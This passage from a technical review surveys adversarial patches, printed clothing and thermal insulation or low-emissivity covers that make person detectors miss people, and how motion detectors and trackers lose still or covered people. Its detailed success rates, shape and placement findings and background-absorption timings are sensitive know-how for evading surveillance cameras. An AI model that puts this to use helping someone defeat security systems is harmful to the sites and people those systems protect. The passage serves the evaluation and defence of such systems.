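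The pattern did transfer to some models. It was almost as damaging to the two smallest versions of YOLOv5 as to its target. Detection performance dropped less on YOLOv5m and Faster R-CNN, but the pattern still accounted for most of the drop. Someone assessing an installed system therefore cannot assume that a published patch will either work or fail on it.

Bagley and colleagues also computed two patches of their own, made of flat-coloured areas, which survive resizing better than fine detail. The one that worked better on YOLOv2 lowered AP to 16.28 on that model, but only to 77.83 on YOLOv5x. Both teams computed their patches on YOLOv2 alone and suggest that using several models would improve transfer, so these results do not show the most a patch can do to a detector it was not computed on.

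The percentages in the last column are rough because AP scores can't be added like counts of people, and the effect of covering someone may depend on what the cover shows. Random noise also puts a dense texture on the body that few clothes have, and in the thermal-image study even a random pattern on clothing caused many misses. Some of DETR's 22-point drop may therefore come from the noise's texture rather than from the loss of visible evidence.

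A blank cover is a better control for the loss of evidence. Liang and colleagues used a grey square for this reason, and Bagley and colleagues added a blank screen to their trials with cardboard cut-outs. Testing a blank cover, a noise patch and a computed patch at the same size and position would show how much each step adds.

### Blank covers with a computed outline

A blank cover can also be an effective attack if someone chooses its shape. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) put two plain white patches on each pedestrian and used software to change only the patches' outlines, aiming to defeat an ordinary camera and an infrared camera at once. A printed pattern would not work against the infrared camera, which records heat, but both cameras can pick up the outline of a piece of insulating material.

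The software started with circles. It repeatedly altered and combined their outlines, tested the resulting shapes on the detectors, and kept those that lowered the confidence scores most. It needed only those scores, not the network's weights. The test used 120 pairs of photographs in which the detectors had found the pedestrian with high confidence, so AP without a patch was again 100%.

With the computed outlines, the AP of YOLOv3 on the ordinary photographs fell by 99.19 points. The team then replaced the outlines with simple shapes such as circles, squares and triangles, keeping the patches' size and position the same, and AP fell by an average of only 20.73 points. Both detectors missed the pedestrian in 73.33% of cases with the computed outlines and 5.23% with the simple shapes. The computed outlines also reduced the AP of Faster R-CNN on the ordinary photographs by 89.38 points.

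The surface was blank in both conditions, so the difference must come from the outline. A white patch on darker clothes creates strong edges, and edges are among the first features a detector computes. A patch with a plain surface but a designed shape falls between a plain cover and an adversarial patch. A tester who uses a blank board as a control should therefore give it an ordinary shape, chosen without looking at the detector's scores.

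In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) tested the effects of a patch's shape and position separately, using only infrared photographs. Their software had full access to a YOLOv3 detector and used it to choose which part of the body a uniform patch should cover. They then replaced the computed shape with five ordinary shapes, or the computed position with five random ones, and averaged the results. The table shows the share of images in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

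| | Ordinary shape | Computed shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0% | 59.68% |
| Computed position | 54.16% | 93.60% |

An ordinary shape in a random position hid nobody, but choosing just the shape or just the position hid more than half of the pedestrians. These are infrared results, and the 54.16% may not hold for a white or grey board in front of an ordinary camera. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the same team's longer study of white patches, also used software to choose both shape and position, and reports success rates of over 80%.

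The infrared experiment also shows that shape and pattern differ only in degree. The loss function included terms that made the covered pixels gather into a solid patch. Without those terms, the attack succeeded in every image, but the cover broke up into a texture like a QR code. A solid patch with a computed outline is in effect a very coarse two-tone pattern, with one tone from the material and the other from the body.

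Both experiments represent a worst case, because the software computed a new shape for each photograph. Someone walking past a camera cannot recut a patch for every frame. In the first experiment, moving the white patches by five pixels also lowered the joint success rate from 73.33% to 55.00%. The figures for ordinary shapes are more relevant to accidental occlusion.

### Searching for the worst position

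Several attacks on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows without locating it, begin by searching for the best place to put a plain rectangle. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes one called the rectangular occlusion attack. The software slides a grey rectangle across a photograph of a face or a traffic sign and records the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, at each position. It keeps the rectangle where the loss is highest, then fills it with computed noise. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and 5% of a sign image.

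In the examples that Wu and colleagues show, the search placed the rectangles over the eyes or the upper lip, which they note also made the faces harder for people to recognise. So the search partly finds the places where a cover removes the most useful evidence. But the grey rectangle is only used to choose where to put the noise, and the experiment was not designed to measure how much the rectangle alone harms recognition.

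*PatchAttack* (2020) describes three versions of an attack on classifiers. The first places three grey rectangles of any size and proportions on the image, the second adds a choice of colour, and the third adds texture. The paper concludes that more complex patches make stronger attacks. This fits the results for person detectors, where a computed pattern is far more effective than noise or an ordinary picture.

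Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) simulated occlusion by deleting data instead of adding a cover. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, they tested networks that recognise objects from their three-dimensional shape. One of these, PointNet, takes a point cloud, a set of positions on an object's surface such as a laser scanner produces. Because nothing replaced the deleted points, any loss of accuracy came from the missing evidence.

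One study compared deleting points at random with choosing which points to delete. PointNet computes 1,024 features for every point, but for each feature it passes on only the highest value across the object. Deleting a point that supplies none of these highest values changes nothing, and in objects of 2,048 points, only about 450 to 500 points supplied any. The attack deletes points from this smaller group one at a time, keeps the deletions that lower the network's confidence in the right answer, and finally restores any points it did not need to remove.

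On 200 objects from a standard collection of 3D computer models, PointNet was 82.5% accurate with all the points present. Deleting a random quarter of the points only reduced its accuracy to 79.4%, but deleting a chosen quarter reduced it to 17.9%. The accuracy of VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes instead of using separate points, fell from 76.1% to 60.9% with random deletion. Deleting chosen parts, at most 6.5% of the object, reduced it to zero. In one example, deleting 32 points made PointNet label a man in a winter coat as a plant. The search for what to delete ran for only a few seconds per object, so a longer search could have found smaller deletions.

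PointNet lost less accuracy on real laser scans of cars, trucks and other objects in streets. Deleting a random quarter of the points lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 72.5%, and deleting a quarter selected by the attack lowered it to 49.5%. VoxNet's accuracy fell further, from 71.5% to 55.5% with random deletion and to zero with selected deletion.

No box or hand could delete scattered points like this, because a solid object hides everything behind it. Random deletion is also unrealistic, since it thins out the whole shape but leaves its outline intact. The networks also only had to name objects that had already been isolated from their surroundings, so the percentages do not carry over to cameras that look for people. Still, the gap between random and chosen deletion suggests that graded benchmarks can mislead, because they average over whatever covers were in the street. A detector that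 usually finds people who are 25% covered may fail badly when the hidden quarter is the one it relies on most.

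## Physical trials with people, cut-outs and clothing

In the image experiments, the detector received the pixels the software had computed. When someone carries a printed pattern past a camera, the ink, cloth, air and camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the detector. Physical trials test how much of the effect remains after these changes. They require prints, volunteers and hours of filming, so most involve only a handful of people, who pose or turn on request.

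### What printing and filming change

Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and clothes fold and stretch. To account for this, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, matched the colours in their simulation to those of printed fabric. They computed two camouflage patterns, one with simulated stretching and wrinkling and one without, and made T-shirts and trousers from each. They filmed three actors in the clothes and ran the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage. The attack success rate was 85.94% for the pattern computed with stretching and wrinkling, 19.27% for the one computed without, and 0% for a random camouflage pattern.

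A flat board turned 45 degrees away from the camera looks only 71% as wide, and a print on a body partly disappears around the side. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* includes a digital test of the effect of a partial view. The complete patch by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 0.352, but pieces cut at random from a sheet tiled with copies of the patch lowered it only to 0.827.

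Distance removes detail. A board 41 m away is about a twelfth as wide and as tall in the picture as the same board at 3.5 m, so it covers less than a hundredth as many pixels. Earlier attacks had simulated distance by simply shrinking the pattern. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), built a more realistic model by photographing printed colour samples at seven distances from 4 to 40 m. Its first step accounts for the air, which scatters some of the target's light away and some of the sky's light towards the camera:

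*I*(*d*) = *I* × e^(−*βd*) + *S* × (1 − e^(−*βd*))

*I* is the target's colour close up, *S* is the colour of the sky behind it, *d* is the distance and *β* is the strength of the scattering. If e^(−*βd*) is 0.9, the camera records nine parts of the target's colour to one part of the sky's. The second step adds blur. Many cameras have a filter that slightly smears the light before it reaches the chip, which stops fine stripes from producing false patterns. Each sensor also averages the light that falls on it. The last step imitates the sharpening, contrast and colour changes that cameras apply to make pictures look better.

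The model's error, measured against real photographs, stayed at about 0.11 from 4 to 40 m, while the error from simple shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16. The better simulation also revealed a conflict between designing for short range and designing for long range. A detector responds to both fine texture and large shapes close up, but only the large shapes remain visible at long range, and those that work there may not work close up. In digital tests, two patterns that Cheng and colleagues computed without allowing for this conflict each did well at either short or long range, but not both.

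### From boards to whole garments

Thys and colleagues printed their 2019 pattern on a board for a person to hold. Bagley and colleagues describe the physical test of that board as qualitative, so there is no success rate to compare with those from later tests. In 2020 Xu and colleagues put a pattern on a T-shirt and allowed for wrinkles in the cloth. Cheng and colleagues used the same method to compute a pattern for printing on paper, and the print's attack success rate averaged only 22% over distances from 3.5 to 41 m.

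*Adversarial Texture* extended the pattern to the whole garment, so that the camera would see some of it from any side. Three volunteers turned slowly in a circle 2 m from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the ASR against YOLOv2 was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt. Clothes with random colours scored 9.2%. The random print covers the body in the same way, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern. The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera saw less of them.

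Hu and colleagues tried to make such patterns less conspicuous with camouflage clothes. In a survey of 93 people, one of the patterns scored 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two common textures. The attack success rate stayed above 61.5% when the actor was less than 4 m from the camera. All three actors were between 175 and 178 cm tall, so the trial provides little evidence about how the clothes would work on people of other builds. These experiments used undefended detectors, whereas *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested clothes against nine defences.

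### Cardboard people and a screen

Volunteers never stand exactly the same way twice, which makes it hard to compare two patterns fairly. Bagley and colleagues therefore used six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities instead, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They put a flat screen in front of each cut-out and showed one pattern after another without moving anything. As controls, they showed random noise and a blank black screen, which acted as a plain cover the same size as the patterns. Few other physical trials include a plain cover of matching size.

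The team filmed the cut-outs from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to each side and 20 degrees above and below. They took YOLOv2's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores for each pattern. This average measures how far a pattern lowers the score, not how often the detector misses the target.

Detection scores also tended to fall with distance for cut-outs without a computed pattern, so counting misses can make a pattern seem stronger at a distance than it is. For example, suppose a cut-out behind the black screen scores 0.9 at 2 m and 0.6 at 9 m, and a computed pattern lowers both scores by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses only the distant cut-out, even though the pattern has the same effect at both distances. In the actual trial, the computed patterns tended to weaken with distance, but erratically, with large jumps in the scores at some distances.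 Bagley and colleagues suspect losses in the camera and changes in ambient light.

The researchers expected the patterns to work best face-on and to weaken steadily towards the sides. This was only roughly true, and some patterns still lowered the score considerably at the widest angles. Their own two flat-coloured patches generally did better than the one by Thys and colleagues across distances and angles.

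The method leaves out much of what weakens a pattern in practice. A screen doesn't crease, and it can show colours that a printer may not match. Cardboard people don't bend, breathe or swing their arms. When Bagley and colleagues tested the patches on real people who turned, shifted sideways and stretched out their limbs, the patches had only partial success and failed in most of the turned and shifted positions.

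The team also ran physical tests on detectors other than YOLOv2, but found that the patterns' effect transferred too weakly to report. If other teams also leave out weak transfer results, the published figures make printed patterns look more effective than they are against detectors they weren't designed to defeat.

### Trials from 3.5 to 50 metres

Cheng and colleagues tested real people over a much larger range of distances. Five volunteers aged 25 to 55 took part, and each result is the average of three trials with different people in different places. The volunteer held a 72 by 50 cm paper print while a colleague took about 30 phone pictures at each of seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. That gives over 600 pictures per pattern, but pictures of one person in one place are very similar, so three trials are still a small sample.

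The pattern had an average ASR of 74% against YOLOv5, the model it was computed on, compared with 5% for a print of random coloured blocks of the same size. A board this size hides most of the torso, so covering the torso evidently does little by itself to stop YOLOv5 from detecting a person who is otherwise in clear view. This agrees with the graded benchmarks, in which most detectors worked well until more than about half of the body was covered. The coloured blocks were not a blank surface, but their low ASR shows that neither the board nor a random texture could account for the 74%.

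A second set of trials, at eight other distances, shows that an average over distances can hide large variation. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv5 missed.

| Distance | Computed pattern | Random blocks | No print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 m | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 m | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 m | 97 | 15 | 0 |
| 38 m | 73 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 m | 65 | 20 | 29 |
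| 50 m | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The average for the computed pattern is 76%, but that includes the 100% at 50 m, where the detector missed almost everyone anyway. The pattern was most effective from 15 to 28 m. At 5 and 9 m, which are common distances for an indoor camera, the detector still found about 60% of the people carrying it.

The most informative physical evidence on transfer comes from Cheng and colleagues, who also tested printed patterns on models the patterns were not computed for. The next table gives ASRs in per cent, averaged over the original seven distances. One pattern was computed on YOLOv5 and the other on two versions of Mask R-CNN at once.

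| Detector | Random blocks | Pattern from YOLOv5 | Pattern from two Mask R-CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 5 | 74 (target) | 79 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet version | 7 | 34 | 74 (target) |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin version | 12 | 29 | 71 (target) |
| Faster R-CNN | 9 | 26 | 77 |
| RetinaNet | 19 | 34 | 87 |
| YOLOv8 | 4 | 49 | 80 |
| Deformable DETR | 6 | 63 | 75 |

The pattern from YOLOv5 lost much of its effect on most other models. On RetinaNet, its ASR was only 15 points higher than the random blocks' ASR. The pattern from two models transferred far better, and even did slightly better on other models than on its own targets. Each number comes from three trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two patterns is too large and consistent to dismiss.

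The team also made clothes, which had an average attack success rate of 76% against YOLOv5 when seen from the front and back, compared with 37% for clothes made with a variant of the *Adversarial Texture* method and nearly zero for random and ordinary clothes. From the side, the team's clothes had a success rate of 61%.

### Strong transfer in two 2026 papers

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong transfer among eight detectors, but those results come from images with the patches pasted in. They are also hard to interpret, because the paper's text and table differ on which models were the targets and which the patches were computed on. A patch computed on YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN with a mean AP of 1.15% if the table's labels are right, and 44.25% if the text is right.

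Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle and report high success rates in a graph, with the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 m. In describing these trials, they do not name a detector or mention a plain cover of the same size.

The paper treats 1.5 m as far range, but few security cameras are that close to the people they film. At such distances the picture may not contain the whole person. A lens with a 50-degree vertical field of view takes in only 47 cm of height at 0.5 m, so a 24 cm patch would fill half the height of the picture. The patch would hide much of the visible body and most of the rest would be outside the picture, so the detector could miss the person whatever was printed on the patch.

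*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-sleeved top and trousers designed to hide people from drones. In computer-generated images, the pattern computed on Faster R-CNN had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.02% on that model. Its ASR was 95.60% on both Mask R-CNN and FCOS, another detector, but 56.34% on YOLOv9 and 40.32% on YOLOv3. A second pattern, computed on YOLOv8, reached 66.86% on YOLOv8 and 13.64% on YOLOv9. How well a pattern transfers evidently depends on both the model it was computed on and the model it is tested on, and it won't necessarily work well on a newer version from the same family.

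In the physical trial, a drone filmed one person outdoors in clothes with the Faster R-CNN pattern, while pose, angle and distance varied. The team ran five detectors on the video, including RetinaNet, SSD and YOLOv8, and graphed the success rates. They conclude that the clothes remain effective on real people, but they give no distances for the trial and no result for the same person in plain clothes. Cut-outs became harder to detect at only 9 m even without a computed pattern, so a drone may well miss some people in ordinary clothes too.

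### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent disagreement over transfer comes from comparing digital tests with physical ones. The strongest figures in the two 2026 papers come from digital tests. Bagley and colleagues also found that their patches transferred fairly well to some models when pasted into images, but not when placed in front of a camera.

The number of models used to make a pattern also affects how well it works on other models. Bagley and colleagues made their patches with YOLOv2 alone. Cheng and colleagues' pattern made with YOLOv5 alone also lost much of its strength on most other models, and their patterns transferred well only when they used two models. Someone assessing an installed camera should not rely on the poor transfer of single-model patterns for protection, because an attacker can use several public models.

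Size, distance and pose account for some of the remaining differences. A full outfit shows far more of the pattern than a 24 cm square, and keeps showing it when the wearer turns. The pattern is more likely to work when volunteers hold a board flat towards the camera or turn slowly on the spot than when people walk past with a bag or fold their arms. All these trials used openly available detectors on recorded images, usually with no tracker or alarm rule.

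### Covers for thermal cameras

An ordinary camera records light that surfaces reflect, so ink changes the picture. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, and produces a grey image. Differently coloured inks on a shirt have almost the same temperature and give off almost the same amount of this radiation, so a pattern printed to fool an ordinary camera practically disappears in the thermal image.

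The radiation that leaves a surface is roughly

*R* = *ε* × *σT*⁴ + (1 − *ε*) × *σT*ₛ⁴

where *T* is the temperature of the surface and *T*ₛ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin, and *σ* is a physical constant. The emissivity *ε*, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the surface gives off heat. The first term is the surface's own radiation and the second is what it reflects from its surroundings. A cover can therefore work in two ways. Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outside of the clothes, which lowers *T*. A material with low emissivity, such as metal foil, gives off little heat and mostly reflects the cooler surroundings. Both look dark next to a warm body.

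Both also fail when the surroundings are as warm as the clothes, because *R* is then the same for any emissivity and insulation has no temperature difference to preserve. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026) reports that its insulated clothing no longer showed a clear pattern in weather above about 30 °C.

In that study, eight volunteers wore ordinary clothes, a coat with small pieces of insulation in computed positions, or a coat with the same number of pieces in random positions. They turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from a thermal camera. The team retrained YOLOv9 on thermal images and ran it on 6,000 frames.

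| Clothing | ASR indoors | ASR outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Insulation in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Insulation in computed positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random coat is a good control because it has the same amount of the same material. It accounts for about a quarter of the increase in misses over ordinary clothing, and the arrangement of the pieces accounts for the rest. The same team had earlier found that fully insulated clothing, which blocks more heat, had only a weak effect, presumably because a uniformly cold figure still has the outline of a person.

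Occluding part of the pattern made people easier to detect. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the attack success rate fell from 81.06% to 60.79%, because their arms covered the pieces on the chest. The pattern also quickly lost effect beyond 8 m, where it became too small in the picture.

As with visible prints, transfer improved when the team computed the coat on several models. The coat computed on YOLOv9 alone had a physical ASR of 50.11% on YOLOv8 and 18.55% on DINO. A coat computed on three models reached 68.33% and 57.29%.

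An October study by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, used low-emissivity patches on the upper body instead of insulation. The team used software to compute a pattern that made the detector's features for the person resemble those of the background. They filmed people at 2, 4, 6 and 8 m, from the front and from 45 degrees to each side, and ran YOLOv5 with a threshold of 0.3, much lower than the August study's 0.7. Without a patch, the detector found 98.7% of the people. With a patch, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 94.45%, falling from 98.2% at 2 m to 90.1% at 8 m.

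This physical result is higher than the 81.18% digital ASR that the team measured on a public set of thermal street images, although physical results are usually lower. This is probably because the physical scenes were easier for the attacker. On images the team collected itself, the digital ASR was 95.59%. A gap between digital and physical figures can therefore reflect the choice of scenes as much as losses in printing and filming.

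The background made a large difference outdoors. Chen and colleagues computed separate patterns for vegetation and city streets, and built a device that can switch between patterns by changing its emissivity electrically.

| Patch | ASR in vegetation | ASR in city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Fixed, vegetation pattern | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Fixed, city pattern | 68.57% | 80.43% |
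| Switchable, vegetation pattern | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Switchable, city pattern | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The vegetation pattern hid people in less than a third of the city frames. Switching the device to suit the scene helped, but it still did worse than a fixed patch made for that scene. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55% for the switchable patches, but this figure is in neither table of physical results. The device has a coarser pattern than the fixed patches, and its dark and light areas differ by only 2 to 3 °C in the thermal image. The formula above gives a similar value. With clothes at 30 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the device's change in emissivity of 0.32 makes a surface look about 3 °C cooler.

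Chen and colleagues compared the computed pattern with a plain black patch of the same size only in digital images, where the pattern's ASR was 41% higher. If this means percentage points, as it seems to, the plain patch also hid a considerable share of people. The physical trials had no such control, so part of the 94.45% may come from having a dark rectangle on the chest rather than from its pattern.

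### Ordinary and thermal cameras together

An insulated coat looks like any other coat to an ordinary camera, and a printed pattern barely shows in a thermal image. A system that accepts a detection from either camera should therefore still find someone whose cover works on only one of them. The August study lists several attempts to defeat both, including a board made of materials with different emissivities and clothes with heat-reflecting films. Wei and colleagues designed plain white patches with computed outlines for the same purpose, but in digital tests the patches lost some of their effect when moved by only five pixels, a small shift for something worn by a walking person. Neither of the 2026 thermal studies tried to defeat both cameras, and Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their patch.

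## Video tests of motion detection, tracking and covered lenses

Video contains information that a single frame lacks. Someone behind a pillar may have been in view a second earlier, and a board that hides the person carrying it still moves across the scene. Motion detectors and trackers use this information, but they have their own weaknesses, and neither works when the lens is covered.

### How a still person disappears

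The simplest motion detector, frame differencing, subtracts each frame from the one before and marks the pixels that changed by more than a threshold. It copes well with gradual changes in light, but *Comparative Study of Background Subtraction Algorithms* (Benezeth, Jodoin and colleagues, 2010) points out that it finds only parts of a moving object. Suppose someone carries a blank board 200 pixels wide and moves 5 pixels sideways between frames. Most of the board looks the same in both frames, so only a 5-pixel strip at each edge changes, together about 5% of the board's area. If the person stops, nothing changes and the detection ends at once.

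Background subtraction compares each frame with a stored picture of the scene instead. Light and furniture change, so the software keeps updating the stored picture, often with a running average:

*B*(*t*) = (1 − *a*) × *B*(*t* − 1) + *a* × *I*(*t*)

*I*(*t*) is a pixel's brightness in the new frame, *B*(*t*) is the stored brightness and *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The software marks a pixel as moving if *I*(*t*) and *B*(*t*) differ by more than the threshold.

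The same update gradually absorbs a person who stands still. Suppose their coat is 40 grey levels brighter than the wall behind it, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each frame removes 1% of the remaining difference, so the difference after *n* frames is 40 × 0.99ⁿ. It falls to a threshold of 20 after 69 frames, or about 2.8 seconds at 25 frames a second. The next table gives times for other cases.

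| Initial difference from the background | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 grey levels | never detected | never detected |
| 25 grey levels | 0.9 s | 9 s |
| 40 grey levels | 2.8 s | 28 s |
| 100 grey levels | 6.4 s | 64 s |

The first row shows camouflage. If a cover's brightness is close enough to the background's, this method misses it even while it moves.

Absorption also causes false detections later. If the person in the example stands still for 10 seconds, the stored picture is then about 37 levels too bright where they stood. When they walk away, the software marks a person-shaped patch of bare wall for another 2.4 seconds. *ViBe*, a paper on a widely used background subtraction method, calls such a patch a ghost.

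A lower learning rate delays absorption, but the stored picture also adapts more slowly when a cloud passes or somebody switches on a lamp. Another remedy is to stop updating the pixels that the software has marked as moving. A person who stands still then stays marked, but so does a moved chair, until another rule clears it. *Wallflower*, by Toyama, Krumm and colleagues, adds a component that fills in the plain interior of moving objects, and another that detects sudden changes across the whole frame and swaps in a better background.

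Mixture models store several colours for each pixel, so a pixel can alternate between leaves and sky without setting off the detector. They also absorb still objects into the background. In the version that Benezeth and colleagues describe, each colour has a weight that grows when the colour appears and shrinks when it doesn't. Suppose a pixel has always shown a wall, and a person then stands still in front of it. The learning rate is 0.01, and the leading colours count as background until their weights total more than 0.7. The wall's weight drops below 0.7 after 36 frames, and the colour of the person's coat then joins the background, however much it differs from the wall.

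### Scores on CDnet

The main public test of these methods is CDnet, a set of videos in which annotators labelled the moving pixels by hand. *A Novel Video Dataset for Change Detection Benchmarking* (Goyette, Jodoin and colleagues, 2014) describes the first version, which has 31 videos in six categories. *CDnet 2014* (Wang, Jodoin and colleagues, 2014) added 22 videos and five categories. The usual score is the F-measure, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It counts pixels, so a method that finds a person can still score lower if the outline is ragged.

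Goyette and colleagues tested 29 methods on the first version. Objects that stop for a while and then move again count as moving throughout, so a method scores lower if it absorbs a stopped object into the background. On the easiest videos, the median method missed 13% of the moving pixels. On videos with intermittent motion, such as cars that stop and people who leave bags behind, it missed 47%.

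CDnet has no separate category for camouflage because almost every real video contains some. Goyette and colleagues mapped the errors of all 29 methods and found that none decisively solved the problem. The thermal videos are the closest to a test of camouflage, because people and objects at the temperature of their surroundings blend in. The median method missed 40% of the moving pixels in those videos. Insulated clothing like that in the 2026 thermal trials might therefore weaken motion detectors as well as person detectors, though those trials did not test motion detectors.

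The dataset's scoring also excludes some of the pixels that matter most for occlusion, those where sparse bushes or dirty windows partly hid a moving object. Annotators labelled these pixels as unknown, so a high score is not evidence that a method can detect someone partly hidden by bushes.

Newer methods score much higher. The table below compares four on the 2014 version. SuBSENSE is a hand-designed method from the mid-2010s. BSUV-Net 2.0 is a neural network designed for scenes outside its training data. ZBS (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) runs an object detector and then checks which objects have moved. The last column comes from *Thinking from Another Side of the Box* (Lambert, Piérard and colleagues, 2026), which used networks trained on 200 frames from each test video.

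| Category | SuBSENSE | BSUV-Net 2.0 | ZBS | Lambert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Intermittent motion | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Thermal | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Night | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| All 11 categories | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The last column is not a fair comparison with the others, because a network trained on frames from a scene can partly memorise it. The second version of the network FgSegNet scored 0.98 when trained on frames from the test videos, but An and colleagues report that FgSegNet scored only 0.37 on videos it was not trained on, and 0.20 on those with intermittent motion. Lambert and colleagues checked for memorisation by leaving one video out of training, and their networks still scored 0.97 on it. That video shows a highway and belongs to the easiest category, so the score is weak evidence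 of how well the networks would detect a person standing in a dark yard.

Lambert and colleagues' method combines a line of pixels over time into a single image. A still background appears as parallel streaks, and a moving person breaks them. Lambert and colleagues note that someone who stops no longer breaks the streaks and merges into the background, so even a learned method can lose a still person if it relies on change.

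Other sensors may help with some of the hard cases. *Instance-Level Moving Object Segmentation from a Single Image with Events* (2025) combines ordinary images with data from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, and reports gains on night videos and intermittent motion. The team simulated the event data because CDnet has none, and trained on up to 50 frames from each test video. *CAMotion* (2026) is a video benchmark for camouflage, but its subjects are animals.

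### Combining motion and person detection

A motion detector can report a walking person even when a cover hides them completely, because the moving cover changes the picture. If someone crosses a yard inside a cardboard box, as US Marines did in a trial described in the next section, a person detector may find nobody, but a motion detector can still report the box's movement. If someone stands still in plain view, the motion detector may lose them within seconds, while the person detector can find them in every frame.

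| Scene | Motion detector | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking in plain view | reports | reports |
| Person walking behind a large carried cover | reports | may miss |
| Person standing still in plain view | soon loses | reports |
| Person standing still behind a large cover | soon loses | may miss |
| Branch swaying in the wind | false report | usually nothing |
| Poster of a person on a wall | nothing | may report falsely |

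A system can raise an alarm when either detector reports something or only when both do. Suppose 100 people enter a site: 90 walk in plain view, 5 walk behind boards, and 5 arrive through a blind spot and then stand still in view. If each detector works as in the table, each finds 95 of them. The either-or rule finds all 100, while requiring both finds 90. If the person detector raises one false alarm a week and the motion detector ten a day, the either-or rule can produce 71 false alarms a week, while requiring both produces at most one. An operator who gets 71 false alarms a week may stop checking them, so the extra detections could be of little use.

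Results from An and colleagues' ZBS show the benefit of requiring both object detection and motion. Its detector can recognise about 21,000 kinds of object. When every object it found counted as moving, precision on CDnet was 0.41 and recall 0.89. With the motion test and later refinements, precision rose to 0.88 and recall fell only to 0.84. Much of the initial error must have come from parked cars and other still objects that the detector had correctly found, so these figures don't measure how many false alarms about people a motion test prevents. The motion test also treats still objects as background by design, which is a serious drawback for an alarm system that has to report someone waiting in a doorway.

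Evidence also supports voting among several motion detectors. Goyette and colleagues tried every combination of three of their 29 methods and took a majority vote on each pixel. The best combination had an F-measure of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the best single method. They chose it by its score on the same videos, so it would probably do less well on new ones. All three methods were motion detectors, so they are likely to share a tendency to miss people who stay still.

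Neither set of results tests the either-or rule, which would catch a person behind a moving cover. CDnet scores are based on pixels, not alarms per night, so they cannot show how many false alarms the rule would cause at a real site. One way to limit false alarms is to have the system save a clip for an operator to check when an area about the size of a person moves steadily through a closed site for several seconds and the person detector finds nobody in it. A branch swaying in one place would not trigger this check, but a dog or a rolling bin might.

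### Tracking through brief occlusion

A tracker carries information from one frame to the next, so it can keep following a person through a gap in detection. SORT, a common design that ZBS also uses, estimates each person's speed and predicts where their box will be in the next frame. It then matches the predicted boxes to the new detections by how much they overlap. When a detection is missing, the tracker can continue the path from predictions alone for a limited number of frames.

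Suppose a person's box is 50 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels to the right per frame. They pass behind a pillar and the detector misses them for 15 frames, so the tracker moves the predicted box 60 pixels. If the person kept the same pace, the predicted box matches their real box when they reappear. If they slowed to half that pace, their real box is 30 pixels behind the prediction. The two boxes then overlap by 20 pixels out of a combined width of 80, which gives an IoU of 0.25. A tracker that requires at least 0.3 rejects the match and starts a new path, as it would for a second person. It also starts a new path if the person stays behind the pillar longer than the tracker's time limit.

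Some trackers also compare appearance, such as clothing colours, so they can restore an identity even when the predicted position is wrong. This works less well when several people wear the same uniform, or when the cover still hides most of the clothes. Trackers can also swap the identities of two people who cross paths. Background subtraction makes crossings harder to follow because, as Benezeth and colleagues explain, it merges two overlapping people into a single moving shape that later software has to separate.

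Tracking therefore helps most when the cover stays in place while the person walks past it. A carried board moves with its carrier, so the gap in detection may last for the whole visit. Many trackers also need several detections before they start a path, so they may never start one for a person who is detected only occasionally. A later section explains how scattered misses lead to a missed alarm.

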